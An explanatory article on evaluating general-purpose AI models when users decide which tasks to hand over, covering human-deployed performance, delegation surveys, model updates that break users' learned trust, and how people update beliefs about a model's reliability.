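# Evaluating general-purpose AI models when people decide where to use them

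## What it means to evaluate a model when people decide where to use it

A general-purpose AI model is one that people can use for many tasks nobody listed in advance. The main examples today are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Evaluating such a model means finding out how well it will do its tasks, which is difficult because people decide what those tasks are.

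The owner of a small business might try a model on the notes from her last few meetings and find that it summarizes them well. She now wonders whether it could also answer clients' emails, where a wrong price or an invented delivery date could lose her a client. She hasn't tried it on emails and has no score to consult, so she will decide based on the summaries and a guess about how similar the two jobs are. She may trust the model too much and send clients bad emails, or be too cautious and keep writing emails that it would have written well.

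Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, use a similar business owner to argue that the evaluation should include her choice. Deciding whether to give a model a particular task is a deployment decision, and two equally able models can give very different results in use if people make that decision well for one and badly for the other.

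### The assumption behind a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers on which researchers score models. A simple example is the test for a sentiment classifier, a program whose only job is to label customer reviews positive or negative. Its developers collect thousands of reviews, have people label them, train the program on most of them and hold back the rest. Then they run the program on the held-back reviews and count how often its labels match the human ones. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, describe this holdout test as the typical way to evaluate task-specific AI.

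Vafa and colleagues write the result as a weighted average. Let x be a task and f(x) the answer of model f, and let t(x, f(x)) be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

score = Σ p(x) · t(x, f(x)),

where the sum runs over all tasks and p(x) is the weight of task x in the test. With 1,000 reviews of equal weight, p(x) is 1/1,000 for each, and a classifier that labels 920 of them correctly scores 0.92. The evaluator settles p(x) beforehand and keeps it the same for every model, so that the scores are comparable.

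The figure of 0.92 describes performance on the test, and using it as a forecast means assuming that the reviews in use will resemble those in the test. As Vafa and colleagues point out, this assumption can fail even for a classifier. One built on film reviews may do badly on complaints about washing machines, because the inputs have changed, which researchers call distribution shift. But the assumption is usually fair for a sentiment classifier, because whoever installs it will use it to classify sentiment. Wang and colleagues give the reasons more systematically. Evaluators know what to measure from the training objective, they can state the limits on the range of inputs, and a second evaluator with the same data can repeat the test.

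Little of this applies to a general-purpose model. Developers train a language model to predict missing or upcoming words in text, which nobody wants to buy as a service. So evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning or linguistic understanding instead, typically with multiple-choice or yes/no questions. Wang and colleagues call the link between such scores and performance on specific real tasks "often quite tenuous". How a test weights different tasks is also a problem. If a model handles 90% of meeting summaries well and 60% of client emails, a test with equal numbers of each gives 75%. That is too low for an owner who hands over only the summaries and too high for one who hands over only the emails.

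Vafa and colleagues think it infeasible to write a benchmark for every possible task. One reason, according to Relins and Birks (2026) in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint on policing, is that a new use of a general-purpose model takes only a prompt, so uses multiply faster than tests. They add that much of the output is free text, which has no settled standard of correctness. Even where an automatic check exists, it may not be enough. They cite Rein's 2025 tests on programming tasks, in which code that passed the automatic checks was often still unfit for use.

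Relins and Birks recommend a pause on operational use of general-purpose models in policing. Their argument is largely conceptual, and it probably overstates how helpless users are. The business owner could take two hundred old emails, have the model draft replies and grade the drafts herself. That test would have a clear target and scope, but she could run it only after settling on emails as the job.

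### Three decisions that a user makes

Besides choosing the task, she affects the result by deciding how to ask and whether to accept the answer.

Data from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reflect people's choices about which tasks to give the model. Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their sessions in the June edition of its Economic Index, a recurring report on how people use Claude. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic considers this gap consistent with managers using Claude for things other than managing. Many respondents named judgement and management as abilities that AI lacks. They may be right, but the session data cannot show whether they are, because the data exclude tasks that people keep for themselves.

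Deciding how to ask includes choosing the wording of the request, the material to provide and the number of follow-ups. Wang and colleagues stress that the same model can behave very differently on what looks like the same task, depending on the prompt and other adaptations. People's habits also differ widely. In Anthropic's chat and Cowork products, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, its tool for longer and more independent work, the median session that produced one had a single human prompt. According to Anthropic, the requests were similar.

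The user's last decision is whether to send the draft, correct it or throw it away. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), the company's economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 firms that use Claude. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the obstacle that interviewees raised most often, 49 times, was the volume of AI output that people have to check. After automation, staff at one firm still spent more than ten minutes on checks that now needed only two. A better model alone would not have saved that extra time. The firms are all Anthropic customers and the evidence is mostly what people said in interviews, so the counts are a poor guide to firms in general.

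In practice the three decisions affect one another. For example, someone who has corrected the same kind of draft three times may stop giving the model that kind of task. The decisions are still worth separating because evaluations differ in which ones they leave to the user.

| Kind of evaluation | Which task to hand over | How to ask | Whether to accept the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Evaluator chooses | Evaluator chooses | Nobody; the evaluator grades the answer |
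| Surveys of what people infer from a model's answers, and scores for how predictable it is to them | People state the belief behind the choice | Researcher chooses | Outside the study |
| Experiments on relying on an answer | Researcher chooses | Usually the researcher | User chooses |
| Team evaluation, which scores a person and a model together | Researcher chooses | User chooses | User chooses |
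| Field experiments with a free choice of tasks | User chooses | User chooses | User chooses |
| Records of ordinary use | User chooses, but withheld tasks leave no trace | User chooses | User chooses, mostly out of sight |

The study designs in the table have different strengths and weaknesses, so their order is not a ranking. A study that leaves all three decisions to the user comes closest to ordinary use, but if the results are poor, the researcher may not be able to tell whether people picked the wrong tasks, asked badly or accepted errors. A benchmark isolates the model's ability under one way of asking, but it provides no information about the user's decisions.

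### Which human is in the loop

MIT's news article about the paper by Vafa and colleagues, *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), quotes Rambachan as saying of general-purpose tools that "we have to take the human in the loop into account". He means the user, such as a graduate student wondering whether a model can help with a particular email or a clinician deciding which cases to consult it on. "Human in the loop" is an old phrase that elsewhere refers to people with quite different jobs.

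Some of them are raters, whom developers pay to grade or compare a model's outputs. Developers use the grades to train the model or to score answers to questions that have no answer key. A rater works on tasks that someone else chose and has no stake in whether the answer is useful. Lubars and Tan, whose 2019 survey is discussed below, use the phrase for a related role, in which people help the machine by handling edge cases, adding to its training data and refining its output.

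Policy documents are usually written with a supervisor in mind, someone who reviews or approves an output before anyone acts on it, or who can stop the system. Relins and Birks criticise this safeguard. They argue that a reviewer can find the errors in a model's long analysis only by already knowing the right analysis or by working it out again, in which case the model has saved no labour. The argument is strong for a summary of documents that the reviewer has not read, but weaker where checking takes less work than writing, as when the business owner sees at a glance that a draft quotes last year's price.

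The roles of user and supervisor overlap, since a user who reads a model's draft before sending it does some supervising. But a supervisor checks the model's work on a task somebody has already chosen to give it, and the user makes that choice. So a firm can have excellent supervisors and still give the model the wrong job.

### Where the argument comes from

Research on dividing work between people and machines goes back to the 1950s, and most of it has compared how well each does a task. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) instead studied which tasks people would want to hand over. They surveyed American workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, about 100 tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to cleaning the house. Each respondent saw one task and rated statements about their motivation, the task's difficulty and risk, and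 their trust in the AI on a five-point scale. They then picked one of four arrangements: no AI (1), a person leads and the AI assists (2), the AI leads and a person assists (3), or full automation (4). Half of the 1,000 responses concerned tasks respondents would do themselves, and half concerned tasks they would ask someone else to do.

Few respondents chose full automation, and the most common answer was that a person should lead. None of the 100 tasks had an average rating closest to full automation. Scheduling an important business meeting averaged 3.0, where higher ratings mean more automation. Reading bedtime stories to one's child averaged 1.8, although respondents considered it less risky than scheduling the meeting, and explaining a cancer diagnosis and its treatment to a patient averaged 1.4.

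Trust in the machine's ability correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate, at 0.52 for respondents' own tasks and 0.59 for tasks they would give to someone else. Respondents were less willing to delegate tasks that call for social skills or creativity. Motivation, risk and the wish for an explanation of what the AI does showed no significant correlation after Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests.

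Vafa and colleagues cite this survey for the claim that people often deploy a model where they believe it will perform well. The survey offers only limited support for that claim. A correlation of 0.52 to 0.59 accounts for roughly 27% to 35% of the variation in the answers, so most of the variation has other sources. The same person gave both ratings within a five-minute survey, which may have inflated the correlation. Each version of the survey had only five respondents per task, and they often disagreed. Most importantly, they were judging an imagined AI and had no actual task to hand over to it. Belief in a model's ability is a reasonable first approximation to what drives the deployment decision, and it is the best-supported single factor in these data, but people also keep some tasks, such as bedtime stories, because they like doing them.

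Vafa and colleagues went further by asking where the beliefs come from and by replacing the fixed weights p(x) in the formula for performance with people's choices. Their models, including GPT-4, dated from 2024 or earlier, and people have since delegated much more to models. Anthropic (2026), in the January edition of its Economic Index, classed 45% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 as automated, meaning that the user gave an instruction and little further input, and 52% as collaborative. A person had chosen the task in both groups. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the next edition put the collaborative share at 53% in February 2026. These figures cover one company's users.

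With agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, more happens between a person's choice to use the model and the result. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck, since even non-technical employees would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. The agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, an article on the same study. Anthropic is an extreme case because it has built its workflows around its own product. People can be even less involved elsewhere, as in the automated trading and market operations that PPC Land describes, where software calls the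 model directly and a human is largely absent from the individual exchanges. In those cases, somebody chose the task once, when setting up the program, and that choice covers every answer that follows.

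## Performance on the tasks people choose to hand over

In a benchmark, the evaluator sets the weight of each task, but in ordinary use the weight depends on how often people hand that task over. If the business owner has a model summarize 40 sets of meeting notes and answer 10 client emails in a month, summaries make up 80% of the tasks she gives it and emails 20%. If she had trusted the model less, she might have answered the emails herself.

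Vafa and colleagues call these shares the human deployment distribution and write them h(x|f), which is how often people choose task x when the model is f. They put h in the place of the benchmark's fixed weights p(x):

human-deployed performance = Σ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x)).

The model from the earlier example handles 90% of summaries and 60% of emails well. Summaries make up 80% of the tasks this owner hands over and emails make up 20%, so the model's human-deployed performance with this owner is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 84%. It scores 75% on the evenly split test.

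Unlike p, h depends on the model, so a new model can change the result in two ways: by answering differently and by leading people to hand over different tasks. Vafa and colleagues suggest that people hand over task x when b(x|f), their belief between 0 and 1 about how likely the model is to get x right, is above some threshold. People usually base that belief on a few earlier answers, and the next section covers how they generalize from them. The mathematical results below hold however people choose tasks.

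### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues say that one model dominates another if it gets right every task the other gets right, and perhaps more. The dominant model scores at least as well on any benchmark with fixed weights, because every task that adds to the other model's score adds the same amount to the dominant model's.

This comparison fails when h replaces p, because the same task can have a large weight for one model and none for the other. A short proof in the paper's appendix assumes that the dominant model gets at least one task wrong and that the weaker model gets at least one right. If people give the dominant model only the task it gets wrong, and the weaker model only the task it gets right, the dominant model's human-deployed performance is 0 and the weaker model's is 1.

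Nobody uses models like this. The proof shows that for every such pair of models, some pattern of use reverses the ranking, but not whether real people come close to that pattern. It also applies to two models that differ only in style and get exactly the same tasks right, because the definition of dominance allows a tie. In that case, the whole gap would come from the users.

The paper also has a more realistic example about mathematics, which is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose there are 100 tasks: 50 in arithmetic, 30 in single-variable calculus and 20 in multivariable calculus, which students usually learn last. Model 1 can do only arithmetic. Its user finds this out and gives it only the arithmetic tasks. Model 2 can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its user concludes that it can do any mathematics and gives it all 100 tasks.

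| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it can do | 50 | 70 |
| Benchmark score with equal weights | 50% | 70% |
| Tasks its user hands over | 50 | 100 |
| Right answers in use | 50 | 70 |
| Wrong answers in use | 0 | 30 |
| Human-deployed performance | 100% | 70% |

Model 2 dominates Model 1 and scores 20 points higher on the benchmark. But in use, Model 2 fails 30% of the time, while Model 1 never fails.

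### Success rates and benefit

The user of Model 2 may still be better off. She gets 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, while the user of Model 1 gets 50 right answers and no wrong ones. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and a task that nobody does counts for nothing, Model 1 scores 50 and Model 2 scores 70 − 30c. Model 2 scores higher if c is below 2/3. For example, it scores 55 if c is 1/2 and 40 if c is 1.

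Human-deployed performance is a success rate, so it doesn't measure how much work the model does. It falls when people trust a model too much, but can stay at 100% even if they trust it too little. For example, a cautious user who gave Model 2 only the arithmetic would see a 100% success rate but miss out on 20 right answers in multivariable calculus.

Even a careful user can lose out. With these payoffs, handing over a task is worthwhile if its chance of success is above c/(1 + c). Suppose c is 1.5, so the threshold is 60%, and the user of Model 2 believes it has a 70% chance of getting any given mathematics task right. Her belief is correct on average, and it implies that she should hand over every task. She then earns 70 − 45 = 25 points, half of what she would have earned with Model 1. To do better, she would have to know which 70 tasks Model 2 can do, and she can't learn that from its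 average score.

The comparison changes again if the user can do the remaining tasks herself. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) includes this option in its model of people who take advice from a classifier. If a person would be right with probability a, and the effort of doing the task subtracts λ points, she should accept the classifier's answer when its chance of being right is at least a − λ/(1 + c). For someone who is always right, with λ = 0.5 and c = 1, this threshold is 75%. In the mathematics example, such a person would earn another 25 points by doing the 50 tasks that Model 1 can't do, for a total of 75. That is more than Model 2's user could get even if there were no penalty for errors.

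Using a single value of c is also a simplification, since some errors matter far more than others. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from the consumer version of Claude.ai in April and May 2026. Of the conversations with a task to assess, they classed 44% as consequential, for instance because the work affects outsiders or is hard to undo, and another 12% as high-stakes. About 24% of those involving legal and financial guidance were high-stakes, while help with coursework was mostly low-stakes. A 5% error rate is much worse for someone who needs a contract than for someone who wants help with coursework, even though the success rate is the same.

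### Who chooses the tasks

The argument against relying on a fixed test is that it can rank models wrongly, because people choose which tasks to hand over and their choice depends on the model.

An obvious objection to the first premise is that software increasingly chooses which model to use. A router passes each request to one of several models. An agent breaks an assignment into steps and decides how to carry them out. If programs like these decide which model does what, people's beliefs might seem to matter less.

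Shao and colleagues provide some evidence on how much people still direct the work. They placed 72% of conversations at the level where a person leads and the AI assists, and 18.2% at the two levels where the AI works alone or with minimal human input. The hands-off share was much higher for some jobs, including 58.7% for making presentation decks and 53.3% for converting document formats. These percentages are rough because a language model labelled the conversations. The researchers refined its instructions until it agreed with them on ten conversations for each kind of label, but ten is a small sample, and they measured agreement on the same conversations they used to refine the instructions.

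More importantly, the data exclude Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent products, where the objection is strongest. But the figures also understate the relevant kind of human choice, because even when the AI made a whole presentation by itself, a person had decided to ask for one.

A similar reply works for agents in general. A person still chooses the assignment, even though the agent chooses the steps, so the evaluator can treat the assignment as the task x and score the finished result. With agents, people make fewer deployment decisions, but each covers more work, so a single misjudgement can do more damage.

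The evaluator can treat a router and the models behind it as one system. The business owner still decides whether to give that system her emails. To evaluate one of the models separately, the evaluator would replace h(x|f) with the distribution of tasks the router sends to that model. A router that overrates a model on some kind of task lowers the model's results, just as a person who overrates it does.

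*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) shows how hard such choices can be for software. When a developer replaces a model with a newer version, Sheng and Lu's program compares the probabilities that the two versions assign to the same text, predicts which questions the update has made the model get wrong, and sends those questions back to the old version. When it could send back 10% of questions, it corrected 12 of 45, 8 of 26 and 5 of 17 newly wrong answers in three trials, while sending back questions at random would have corrected about 10%. Compared with always using the new version, overall accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 percentage points. Sheng and Lu offer this only as a proof of concept on small open models, and a commercial router with more data might do much better.

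The objection holds in one kind of case. Once a company has set up a program that uses a model to sort incoming invoices, nobody's opinion of the model affects which invoices arrive. A fixed test on a sample of past invoices is then a good way to evaluate the model, as it was for the sentiment classifier.

### Whether the choice depends on the model

If people gave every model the same mix of tasks, out of habit or because their jobs required it, h would be just another fixed distribution, and a dominant model could never score lower than a model it dominated. An evaluator could also correct a benchmark by taking its task weights from records of use. The assumption of a fixed mix is probably roughly right for some of what people do. An accountant, for example, has spreadsheets to deal with whichever model she uses.

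The tasks people hand over may depend on which model they are using. In Lubars and Tan's survey, trust in the machine's ability was the factor most closely related to willingness to delegate, so a model that people trust more should receive more tasks, and different ones. Chat logs also suggest that people behave differently with a new model. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) compares how 246 users phrased their requests in their last few sessions with GPT-3.5 and their first few with GPT-4. The variety of their phrasing differed significantly, and the paper suggests that a new model may prompt a new round of exploration. This evidence is indirect, because people can phrase requests differently without handing over different tasks. The users had also chosen to try GPT-4, so they may have been unusually keen to experiment. A direct test would give different models to similar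 people and record which tasks they handed over.

If the mix of tasks does change with the model, success rates from ordinary use are hard to interpret. In *Position*, a paper in favour of evaluating people and AI together, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) discuss one such figure from Anthropic's Economic Index, the length of the longest tasks that succeed in real sessions. They argue that it measures the person and the model together, because users select tasks that suit the AI, correct its output and solve parts of the problem themselves. So a model could improve a great deal while its recorded success rate stayed flat, if people responded by giving it harder work. Taking task weights from those records wouldn't solve the problem, because the weights would describe how people used the old model.

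### Updates that undo what users have learned

Even if both premises hold, it follows only that a fixed test can misrank models. Earlier experiments with narrow AI (systems that do one job) provide some evidence that people's decisions can reverse a ranking.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) stresses the importance of users knowing where a system makes its errors. The researchers tested this with a game in which Mechanical Turk workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin made a recommendation for each object. The worker could accept it, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that gave the correct answer but earned nothing. The researchers had assigned the defects at random, so workers couldn't learn to spot them and could earn money only by learning when to trust Marvin.

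Many workers learned when to override Marvin. One played a version in which Marvin was wrong about every small circle. She first learned to override it on small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, and eventually realised that colour didn't matter. Workers scored higher when the rule describing Marvin's errors had fewer parts, and their scores generally fell as the number of visible features increased. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to exclude careless ones, so the results may make learning look easier than it is.

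In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), the same group updated Marvin halfway through a 150-round game, raising its accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers the update was compatible, meaning it removed errors without adding new ones. For example, if Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. For other workers, the update introduced errors where Marvin had been reliable.

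Compatible updates raised the workers' scores, while incompatible ones lowered them below the scores of workers who had kept the old, less accurate Marvin. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have broken even with the old Marvin and earned an average of 1 cent per object with the new one. The incompatible update would therefore have helped anyone who trusted Marvin blindly, but it hurt workers who had learned its weaknesses. Performance later settled again, so the harm may be temporary in a system that rarely changes. With frequent updates, users would have to relearn the system's weaknesses each time.

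A fully compatible update is a dominant model in Vafa and colleagues' sense, because the new version gets right everything the old one did. The experiment shows why dominance often protects users. A worker who keeps overriding Marvin on all blue squares after a compatible update misses a few chances to earn money, but she loses nothing she had before. To do worse with a dominant model, people have to trust it on tasks where they didn't trust its predecessor and where it still fails, as the user of Model 2 did with single-variable calculus. The game didn't involve this kind of new trust, so it supports the claim that higher accuracy can hurt but doesn't demonstrate the full reversal in the proof. The workers also decided whether to accept each recommendation on a job they had already received, which is only part of what a user of a general-purpose model decides.

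Updates to language models rarely preserve all of the old version's right answers. Sheng and Lu measured how many of these answers became wrong in five updates of open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, all five updates raised accuracy, but each lost between 2.6% and 23.6% of the old version's right answers. The update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 raised accuracy by 35.6 percentage points and still lost 4.9% of those answers. Losses on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, were between 25% and 29%. These losses probably exaggerate the problem, because the old versions answered only 28% to 42% of the questions correctly and must have guessed some of those answers.

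These models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered without a separate reasoning phase, so the rates may not apply to the strongest current systems. Newer commercial models also lose some right answers. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) covers models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5 produced losses of 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with a more detailed prompt that used a rubric. So how a user asks can affect how much an update disrupts her work. The losses show that the conditions for Bansal and colleagues' result are common, but neither study involved users, so neither measured how much the losses harm people.

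Developers could also try to train models directly for the user's benefit. Bansal and colleagues did this in their work on the best teammate, using simulated users who followed the payoff rule described above. They tested two kinds of classifier on four real datasets concerning credit, reoffending and hospital deaths. The new training increased the expected benefit, calculated from the classifiers' stated probabilities, in six of the eight comparisons, but the benefit calculated from whether decisions were actually right or wrong fell in all eight. Their argument that the most accurate system needn't be the best partner is still correct, and a constructed dataset in the same paper illustrates it. But on real data they didn't find a less accurate classifier that reliably served its users better.

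### How far results in use can depart from the benchmark

If a model never fails, people can't choose the wrong tasks for it. Some people will therefore expect this problem to disappear soon, because they think models will succeed at nearly everything. Readers can use the formulas to check how far this reasoning holds for a model that fails only occasionally.

Let w(x) be h(x|f) divided by p(x), which is how over-represented task x is in use compared with the benchmark. If emails make up 10% of the benchmark and 30% of use, their w is 3. As long as the benchmark includes every task that people hand over, the formulas give

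human-deployed performance = benchmark score + covariance of w and t.

The covariance is positive if people mostly pick tasks that the model gets right and negative if they mostly pick tasks that it gets wrong. In the mathematics example, it adds 50 points to Model 1's score and nothing to Model 2's, because Model 2's user hands over every task. The benchmark therefore ranks two models correctly unless people choose tasks so much better for the lower-scoring model that the difference exceeds the gap between the benchmark scores.

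The same ratio w puts a limit on errors. If no task is over-represented in use by more than a factor of k, then every error has at most k times its benchmark weight, and

error rate in use ≤ k × benchmark error rate.

If a model has a benchmark error rate of 2% and k = 5, at most 10% of its answers in use will be wrong. The error rate in use reaches 10% only if people hand over each of the failed tasks five times as often as it appears in the benchmark. If the benchmark error rate falls to 0.2% and k stays the same, the limit falls to 1%. So the objection is right that bad choices can do less harm when models are better.

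It is less successful as a defence of rankings. If one model fails on 1% of a benchmark and another on 2%, again with k = 5, the first could fail up to 5% of the time in use and the second not at all. The possible difference is small, but someone using the benchmark to choose between them could still pick the wrong one. And if a single error can lose the business owner a client, a difference of a few percentage points may matter more to her than all the time the model saves.

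The factor k may not stay small, either. When people respond to a better model by giving it work that no benchmark includes, p(x) is zero for that work and no value of k is large enough. k can also be much larger for one person than for the population, because individuals tend to use a model for a few things. If client emails make up 5% of a benchmark and the owner uses the model for nothing else, k is 20 for her. With a benchmark error rate of 2%, up to 40% of her emails could be wrong.

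## How people generalise from one answer to the next

The business owner has watched the model summarize her meeting notes and must guess from that how it would handle her emails. Such guesses follow what Vafa and colleagues call the human generalization function, the rule by which someone who has seen a model answer one question changes their belief about its answer to another.

Call the question she is wondering about x. The belief she starts with, b(x|f), is her prior belief. She then sees the model's answer to a different question, x', and forms a posterior belief, b(x|x', f), which is how likely she now thinks the model is to get x right. The change in her belief is

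Δ(x|x', f) = b(x|x', f) − b(x|f).

Suppose she gives the model a 50% chance of answering a client's email well, then sees it write a good summary and raises her estimate to 65%. Δ is then 15 percentage points. If she hands over only tasks that she thinks have more than a 60% chance of success, that one summary changes her decision. Δ can also be zero, either because she thinks summaries have nothing to do with emails or because she was already so sure the summary would be good that she learned nothing from seeing it.

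The definition doesn't require the rule to be sensible. Vafa and colleagues mention that it could follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, but they set out to learn the actual rule by asking people.

### The survey

In one pair from their survey, x is an arithmetic expression with nested brackets and several negative numbers, and x' is an economics question about how much of their extra income people spend. A respondent first reads the arithmetic and estimates how likely a large language model is to get it right, say 70%. She then sees that the model answered the economics question correctly and estimates its chances on the arithmetic again. If her new estimate is 80%, Δ is 10 points. Respondents who saw the correct economics answer did become more confident about the arithmetic. That confidence would have misled them about Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta,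 which got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong.

The researchers took 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks. MMLU supplied 57 tasks, which cover school and university subjects as well as law, business and medicine. The other 22 came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles and reasoning problems chosen because models did poorly on them. Every question had a single correct answer that software could check. The researchers left out six tasks they thought people would struggle to understand, and any question longer than 750 characters.

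English-speaking respondents came from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting study participants, and had to pass two comprehension checks. Each received $2.50 for judging 15 pairs. The median respondent finished in 12 minutes, or less than 50 seconds per pair. Respondents judged a hypothetical, unnamed model.

These questions can form about 267 million ordered pairs, and in a pilot survey most randomly drawn pairs left beliefs unchanged. To avoid spending most of the survey's budget on such pairs, Vafa and colleagues chose pairs with a bandit, a method that mostly repeats the kinds of choices that have worked so far but keeps trying others. They ran the survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, to predict which pairs would change beliefs. In the next stage, they drew most pairs from the top tenth of BERT's ranking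 and the rest from outside it.

This produced 18,480 examples. A final round added 492 test pairs, bringing the total to 18,972. At least eight people judged each test pair, and the majority decided whether it counted as a change in belief.

The bandit made the data more informative but over-represented pairs that change beliefs, so the share of changes in the full dataset overstates how often one random answer affects what people think about another question. The first stage, with 8,805 responses, gives a better estimate of that rate because the bandit had no survey answers to learn from yet. But random pairs don't reflect how people normally use models either. Someone who has just used a model for meeting notes is more likely to wonder about emails than about immunology, so the related pairs that the bandit favoured may be closer to the inferences people need to make in practice.

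### Predicting when a belief will change

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether a program could predict if a person's belief would change at all, given the text of the two questions and whether the first answer was right. They scored each program by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen test pair that changed beliefs than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

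| Program | What it had to go on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest baseline | Whether the earlier answer was right | 0.60 |
| Second baseline | The same, and whether both questions came from the same task | 0.69 |
| BERT | Full text, trained on the survey data | 0.81 |
| Llama-2 7B | Full text, trained on the survey data | 0.76 |
| Llama-2 13B | Full text, trained on the survey data | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5 | Full text and ten examples in the prompt | 0.54 |
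| GPT-4 | Full text and ten examples in the prompt | 0.64 |

The gap between 0.69 and 0.81 suggests that people respond to the content of the questions in largely similar ways. If each respondent had generalised in their own way, the text of the questions would have helped BERT very little.

The AUC of 0.81 is probably too high, though, because of how the researchers picked the test pairs. They drew two thirds from the top 1% of the bandit's ranking and one third from the bottom 1%. Beliefs changed in 43% of the test pairs. If all of those came from the top group, a program given only which end of the ranking each pair came from would have an AUC of about 0.79. The test is therefore a much better measure of how well a model separates the two extremes than of how well it ranks the pairs in between. It may also favour BERT over the other models, because BERT produced the ranking.

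Vafa and colleagues take the table as a sign that some of the information needed to predict human generalization gets lost as language models grow. The evidence is thin. Llama-2 13B did better than the smaller Llama-2 7B, and the two GPT models saw only ten examples each while the others trained on thousands. The researchers also had to estimate GPT-4's confidence from five sampled answers, so only six scores were possible. The prompts may also have been faulty. The sample prompt in the paper's appendix describes the earlier answer as correct and, a few lines later, as incorrect. This could be a mistake only in the printed example, but if the real prompts contained the same contradiction, it would have hurt the performance of every model given them. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that better prompting might have helped the newer models.

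### Wrong answers change more beliefs than right ones

BERT's predictions for individual pairs of questions mostly look like common sense. It predicted that a model's mistake on a chemistry question would very probably change people's beliefs about a question on metabolism, and that a correct answer about a television sitcom would probably not affect their beliefs about basic arithmetic. It also predicted that a correct answer to an easy question about colour would be unlikely to change beliefs about a hard chemistry question, but that a wrong answer would be more likely to, perhaps because people expect a model that fails at something easy to fail at something hard.

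To see whether this was general, Vafa and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs at random and had BERT predict each one twice, once with the earlier answer right and once with it wrong. BERT's average predicted chance of a change in belief was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. The survey data had the same pattern. Both figures are probably too high for random pairs, because BERT had learned from data in which the bandit had raised the share of changes. The conclusion that wrong answers have more effect is safer than either figure.

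It would be easy to take this as a bias against machines, but people who expect a model to succeed should learn more from a failure. A common way to model this treats the prior belief as a stock of S imagined earlier answers, a share p of them right. After c right answers and w wrong ones, the belief should be

(S·p + c) / (S + c + w).

With p = 0.7 and S = 10, one right answer raises the belief from 70% to 72.7%, while one wrong answer lowers it from 70% to 63.6%. The wrong answer has more than twice the effect, even if the person has no prejudice.

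To tell whether a bias explains anything further, a study has to record how surprising each answer was. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, collected data that allow this. Their 240 participants worked through ten grammar questions, ten travel-planning problems and ten questions about pictures, with the order of the three tasks varying between people. For each item, they chose whether to answer it themselves or let an AI answer. They then learned whether the AI was right and stated how likely they thought it was to be right next time. The AI was a script that correctly answered 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel problems and 90% of the picture questions.

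*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed these data and found that the strongest predictor of whether a stated belief changed was its distance from the outcome. At equal distance, the odds of a change were about 12% lower after a right answer than after a wrong one. This small asymmetry could mean that people are more sensitive to failures, or it could come from the scale, since someone who already says 95% has little room to go up.

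### Several answers in a row

Each survey respondent saw one answer before revising an estimate, while the business owner will have seen dozens. Vafa and colleagues suggest that, under certain assumptions, one could use Bayes' rule to work out the effect of many answers from the single-answer data, but they say this needs testing.

The experiment with the scripted AI is a partial test. Biswas and colleagues compared each change in stated belief with the change that the formula above requires. They estimated S by asking participants, before each task, what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer. People revised their beliefs in the correct direction, but by only about half the required amount. In the worked example, a wrong answer would lower the belief from 70% to roughly 67% instead of 63.6%. On these figures, chaining single-answer results together with Bayes'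 rule would predict that people learn about twice as fast as they do.

Responses varied widely around that average. The reanalysis found that 67.3% of stated beliefs didn't change from one item to the next. When beliefs did change, the size of the change was close to what the formula requires. Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding that people either learn perfectly or not at all, because selecting only the reports that changed will always make people look more responsive. An unchanged report can also hide a small change of mind, since participants may have rounded to the nearest ten, thought two points not worth entering, or grown tired of the question. But some participants certainly missed information in the results. Those who never changed a stated belief in 30 items had seen results about as surprising as everyone else had, and by the end of a task their estimates were about 30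 points from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21 for the rest.

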